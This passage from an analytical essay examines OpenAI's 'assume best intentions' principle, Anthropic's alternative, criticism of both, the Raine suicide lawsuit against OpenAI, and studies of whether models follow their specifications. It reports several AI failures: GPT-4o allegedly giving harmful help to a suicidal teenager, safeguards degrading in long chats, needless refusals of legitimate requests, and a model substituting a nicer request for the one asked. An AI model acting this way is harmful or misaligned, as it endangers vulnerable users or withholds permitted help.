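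Verification therefore replaces the assumption of good intentions for some cybersecurity requests, so even users with innocent reasons don't get the benefit of the doubt until OpenAI has vetted them. This needn't conflict with the ban on asking users about their intent, because the vetting happens outside the conversation. Vetting also helps people whose explanations a model might otherwise hold against them, as happened to the students in Campbell and colleagues' tests.

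But OpenAI can verify who someone is more easily than what they intend. A security professional may be dishonest or test a system without its owner's permission. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have authorisation. In the inequality, vetting probably lowers p for the people admitted, and monitoring makes misuse easier to trace, but neither brings p to zero.

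OpenAI uses age prediction to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 so that it can apply its stricter rules for teenagers. This mostly leaves the assumption of best intentions in place, because a user's age reveals nothing about their motives. A teenager may ask a question as innocently as an adult and still need a more cautious answer. Because OpenAI estimates age without checking identity, it may restrict an adult unnecessarily or leave a teenager without the extra protection.

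### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. Claude may then refuse a very dangerous request even if almost everyone sending it is innocent, and answer a low-risk one even if many are not. This is close to the reasoning behind the inequality.

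In practice the two approaches should often agree. Both would let a model describe common shoplifting methods but not give instructions for a biological weapon. OpenAI also reasons about a whole group of users when it refuses tailored persuasion on the grounds that anyone could pose as the target. But OpenAI does more of this reasoning in advance and gives the model the resulting rule, while Anthropic asks Claude to do more of it during the conversation. Mowshowitz likewise contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the October 2026 revision may have widened the gap.

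OpenAI's approach is easier to predict and to check, and a user can't argue the model out of a fixed ban by giving a more convincing explanation. Anthropic's seems better suited to requests that no specific rule covers but that attract an unusual number of wrongdoers, because under it Claude considers who is likely to send that particular message. Its weakness is that Claude has to guess who those people are, usually from a few lines of text.

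## Criticism, lawsuits and tests of whether models follow it

Critics have argued that the principle is wrong, that it conflicts with OpenAI's other rules, and that the models don't follow it. Each criticism needs its own evidence. For example, a conversation in which ChatGPT behaved badly is poor evidence against the principle unless the model was following it at the time.

### Commentators on the rule itself

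In Mowshowitz's May 2024 review, most of his objections to the principle were about how the model refuses requests. He agreed that the model should never preach when it refuses, but he found a bare "can't" infuriating because a user who gets no reason doesn't know how to fix the request. He also asked what a "good" intention is. OpenAI's later assumption about kindness and truth is a partial answer.

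OpenAI illustrated the principle with three requests. The model would refuse two of them, for racist jokes and a sexually explicit scene, whatever the user's intentions, so assuming good intentions affected only the wording of the refusal. Mowshowitz suggested telling the user that the jokes would violate the model's code of conduct, which gives a reason without passing judgement. He would have let the model write the explicit scene.

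In the third example, a user wants content that makes a competitor look bad, and OpenAI's preferred answer offers to promote the user's own product instead. Mowshowitz thought this much better than refusing, but pointed out that it answers a different question, and he suspected an unstated "good vibes only" rule. His criticism is sound, because a model that replaces a request with a nicer one treats the original as improper, and there is nothing wrong with truthfully pointing out a rival's faults. OpenAI's 2026 warning against models that privately decide what someone "really" wants seems to rule out such substitutions.

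In February 2025 he welcomed the new emphasis on intellectual freedom. He was less happy that the same version told the model never to refuse unless the chain of command requires it, because there might be other reasons not to comply. The disagreement is about cases nobody foresaw. Under OpenAI's rule, a harmful request that falls outside every listed category gets an answer until OpenAI amends the list. OpenAI prefers that risk to having models refuse based on their own moral views.

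Mowshowitz also complained in 2025 that OpenAI chose examples in which the right answer was too easy, and he repeated the criticism after the reorganisation of October 2026. He wrote that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer, so neither a reader nor a model learns what OpenAI wants when those considerations conflict.

The criticism fits some of the principle's 2025 examples. In the insider-trading example, the word "legal", the harmless nature of the explanation, or the honesty of most people asking would be enough on its own to justify answering, so the example doesn't show how much weight good intentions carry. The shoplifting example is more useful because the answer could help a thief. A harder example would have the shopkeeper ask how thieves defeat a particular brand of security tag, because a thief would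 certainly want that information, though an honest shopkeeper might well want it too.

These objections are about the rule's scope and how well OpenAI teaches it. They don't justify assuming the worst of users, and Mowshowitz still regards the Model Spec as a solid document.

### The Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model he used in ChatGPT. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* quotes "assume best intentions" and blames the principle, among other things, for his death.

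The lawyers argue that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google event, cut short its work on the Model Spec, and so wrote contradictory rules. They say the model had to refuse requests for help with self-harm and offer crisis resources, but also had to assume good intentions and could not ask users to clarify their intent. The lawyers call this "an impossible task" because the model had to refuse suicide requests without being able to find out which requests were about suicide.

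The lawyers turn this into a legal claim by listing "conflicting programming directives" among GPT-4o's design defects. They say that under California law, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's danger outweighs its benefits. They argue that GPT-4o fails both tests.

If OpenAI's rules did contradict each other by the time Adam died, a rushed launch in May 2024 explains little of the contradiction. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, five days after the first Model Spec, and the "assume best intentions" principle in that draft did not ban asking about intent. The draft also treated the ban on information that enables self-harm as a rule and the principle as a default, so the ban would have prevailed if the two conflicted. The instruction to "take extra care" with suicide, which the lawyers also criticise, comes from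 the February 2025 version.

The contradiction is also weaker in the Model Spec's text than the lawyers suggest. In the October 2025 wording, OpenAI forbids questions about intent only when the model would use the answer to decide whether to refuse. A model can still ask a distressed user whether he is safe. The limits in "Stay in bounds" also override the principle.

The self-harm rules still help only if the model detects the danger, and a model that favours innocent readings may detect it late. This would matter most early in a conversation, when the user's messages are still ambiguous.

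By Adam's last night, his messages were no longer ambiguous. According to the lawyers, ChatGPT told him it knew what he was asking, then gave him harmful help. They conclude that the principle "overrode every safety protocol". But if the model had recognised that he was suicidal, an assumption of innocence can't explain its answer, because his intent was no longer in doubt.

The lawyers say OpenAI programmed GPT-4o to ignore the accumulated evidence and assume innocence in each new exchange. They report that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. If the model did disregard months of warnings, that was a terrible failure, and it departed from the 2025 Model Spec, which told the model to take a user's history into account where available.

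### The amended complaint

The Raines' lawyers later filed a *First Amended Complaint*, which keeps the passage on best intentions and adds a longer attack on OpenAI's guidance about suicide. Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death* that the family now alleged OpenAI had repeatedly relaxed its restrictions on conversations about suicide. The lawyers had blamed the contradictory rules on haste, but they described the relaxed restrictions as a deliberate choice to keep users engaged.

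They compare three sets of OpenAI's instructions on self-harm. The 2022 guidelines listed self-harm among the kinds of content the model should refuse, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024 OpenAI told the model to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a separate section on risky situations, which told the model to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

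This argument is stronger than the one about best intentions, because an instruction not to quit a conversation applies directly to a user in crisis. But the lawyers read the 2022 guidelines broadly. The guidelines defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't obviously include a teenager saying that he feels suicidal. The lawyers also acknowledge that the February 2025 Model Spec still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

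Opinions differed on whether the move away from flat refusals was a mistake. In his 2024 review, Mowshowitz supported a special override for people in danger of harming themselves or others, but found OpenAI's sample response to a suicidal user partly condescending and "designed by committee".

The lawyers also point out that Adam's use rose after the February revision, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with ten times as many messages containing language about self-harm. This is weak evidence that the revision caused the increase, because publishing a new version of the Model Spec doesn't immediately change a model. To show that the principle affected what GPT-4o told Adam, the family would need OpenAI's training records or internal tests.

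### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists a general denial and several defences, including that ChatGPT did not cause the death, that Adam misused it, and that OpenAI is covered by Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people.

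The model's 100 recommendations of a crisis line count against the theory that the principle caused his death, since they show it wasn't treating his messages as innocent. But they also make it harder for OpenAI to suggest that its system had no signs of danger.

OpenAI bases its misuse defence on its terms of service. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reported that the company cited its rules on users under 18 and on suicide and self-harm. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had ignored the allegation that it twice changed the Model Spec to require the model to discuss self-harm. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* also quoted his objection that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

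OpenAI defends charitable reading partly by leaving misuse to account enforcement. That makes some sense for a shoplifter, who harms someone else and might lose his account. But a ban can't protect a suicidal user who has already harmed himself. The lower threshold for signs of self-harm in the October 2025 text addresses that risk better than OpenAI's terms of service do.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI expressed sympathy for the family and said the original complaint had quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The statement doesn't discuss the principle or the alleged conflict between OpenAI's rules.

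OpenAI has changed the Model Spec since the Raine family sued, but it kept the principle of assuming best intentions. By 27 October 2025 the instruction applied only to ambiguous requests, and in December OpenAI added the stricter guidance for teenagers. The timing doesn't show that the lawsuit prompted either change. In the amended complaint, the Raines' lawyers dismissed OpenAI's new parental controls as cosmetic and objected that it had not restored outright refusals.

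Raine is now part of a much larger proceeding, the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", according to a coordination order, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

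The families and OpenAI are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law and its stricter standards. If the court agrees, the Raines would lose the claim that conflicting instructions are a product defect. They could still pursue their negligence claim, which includes the same allegation, but they would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

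### Testing rules for contradictions

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), researchers looked for contradictions in model specs. They drew up a taxonomy of principles, generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to put one value ahead of another, and compared the answers of twelve leading models.

The method uses disagreement between models to find possible problems in a specification. Models that follow a specification should give similar answers when it clearly settles a case, so if their answers differ widely, the text may contradict itself or leave the case open. In scenarios with high disagreement, the models violated specifications 5 to 13 times as often. The researchers found principles that contradicted each other, passages with more than one reasonable interpretation, and guidance too coarse to distinguish better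 answers from worse ones.

A similar test of the principle might involve a user asking how to find a former partner's new address. The user may need to serve court papers, or may be a stalker. The principle favours the first reading, but the rules on privacy and harm favour caution, so two models trained on the same text could reasonably respond differently.

The study supports the general criticism that specifications contain conflicts, but its main figures don't measure how often this principle is involved. The multiple of 5 to 13 also doesn't show how common violations are. If models broke the rules in 1% of the easy scenarios, they would break them in 5% to 13% of the contentious ones, but a different starting rate would give very different totals. The researchers focused on the parts of specifications about a model's character, and suggest extending the method to the safety sections,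 where the principle's most serious conflicts would arise.

Disagreement can have other causes too. The study found that models from different families consistently favour different values, so two models may disagree because their developers wanted different things. Difficult scenarios may also cause both disagreement and mistakes, even if the text is clear.

OpenAI answers the criticism that its rules conflict by pointing to the chain of command, which determines which rule takes priority once the model knows that both apply. The chain of command doesn't help the model judge whether the man looking for his former partner is a stalker, and most of the difficulty is in making judgments like that.

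### Whether the models follow the principle

With the February 2025 version, OpenAI reported testing its models on a set of prompts that it had created with models and had experts review. It found that they followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system of May 2024 had, but saw "significant room for growth". OpenAI attributed most of the improvement to better alignment and acknowledged that policy changes might explain some of it. A model can score higher without behaving differently if the new text permits something the old one forbade.

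The overall compliance score that OpenAI reported in March 2026 is a poor guide to how well a model follows any one section. If the test gave equal weight to 100 sections, a model that failed every question on the "Assume best intentions" section would lose only one percentage point.

In 2025, outside researchers Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues published *SpecEval*, an automated audit of whether 16 models from six developers follow their developers' published guidelines. The system extracts statements from the guidelines, generates prompts to test each one, and uses models, including the developer's own, to judge the answers. It covered more than 100 statements and found compliance gaps of up to 20% between providers. Using a developer's own model as judge is a minimal test, since a company's models should at least agree about what its rules require. But a judge from the same company may share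 the tested model's mistakes, and the largest gap between providers doesn't show how well any of them follows the principle of assuming best intentions.

Conversation length seems to matter a great deal. In their amended complaint, the Raines' lawyers cite results from the GPT-5 System Card, the safety report that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% on preventing self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in conversations with several rounds. The longer tests may also have been harder in other ways, but OpenAI acknowledged the problem on the day the family sued, writing that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows, and that a model that at first recommends a suicide hotline might eventually give an answer that violates its safeguards.

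This is at least as good an explanation as the principle for what the family's lawyers describe. A model whose safeguards weaken over hundreds of messages could recognise a user's intent and still answer badly, whether or not it had learned to give people the benefit of the doubt. However, the figures measure safeguards against self-harm, and they don't rule out that charitable reading made matters worse.

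Tests by Jordan and by Campbell and colleagues showed that models also err by being too suspicious. Some of the refusals they recorded are behaviour that the principle forbids. GPT-4o's failures in long conversations are the opposite mistake. A single compliance score counts both mistakes alike, even though they need opposite corrections.
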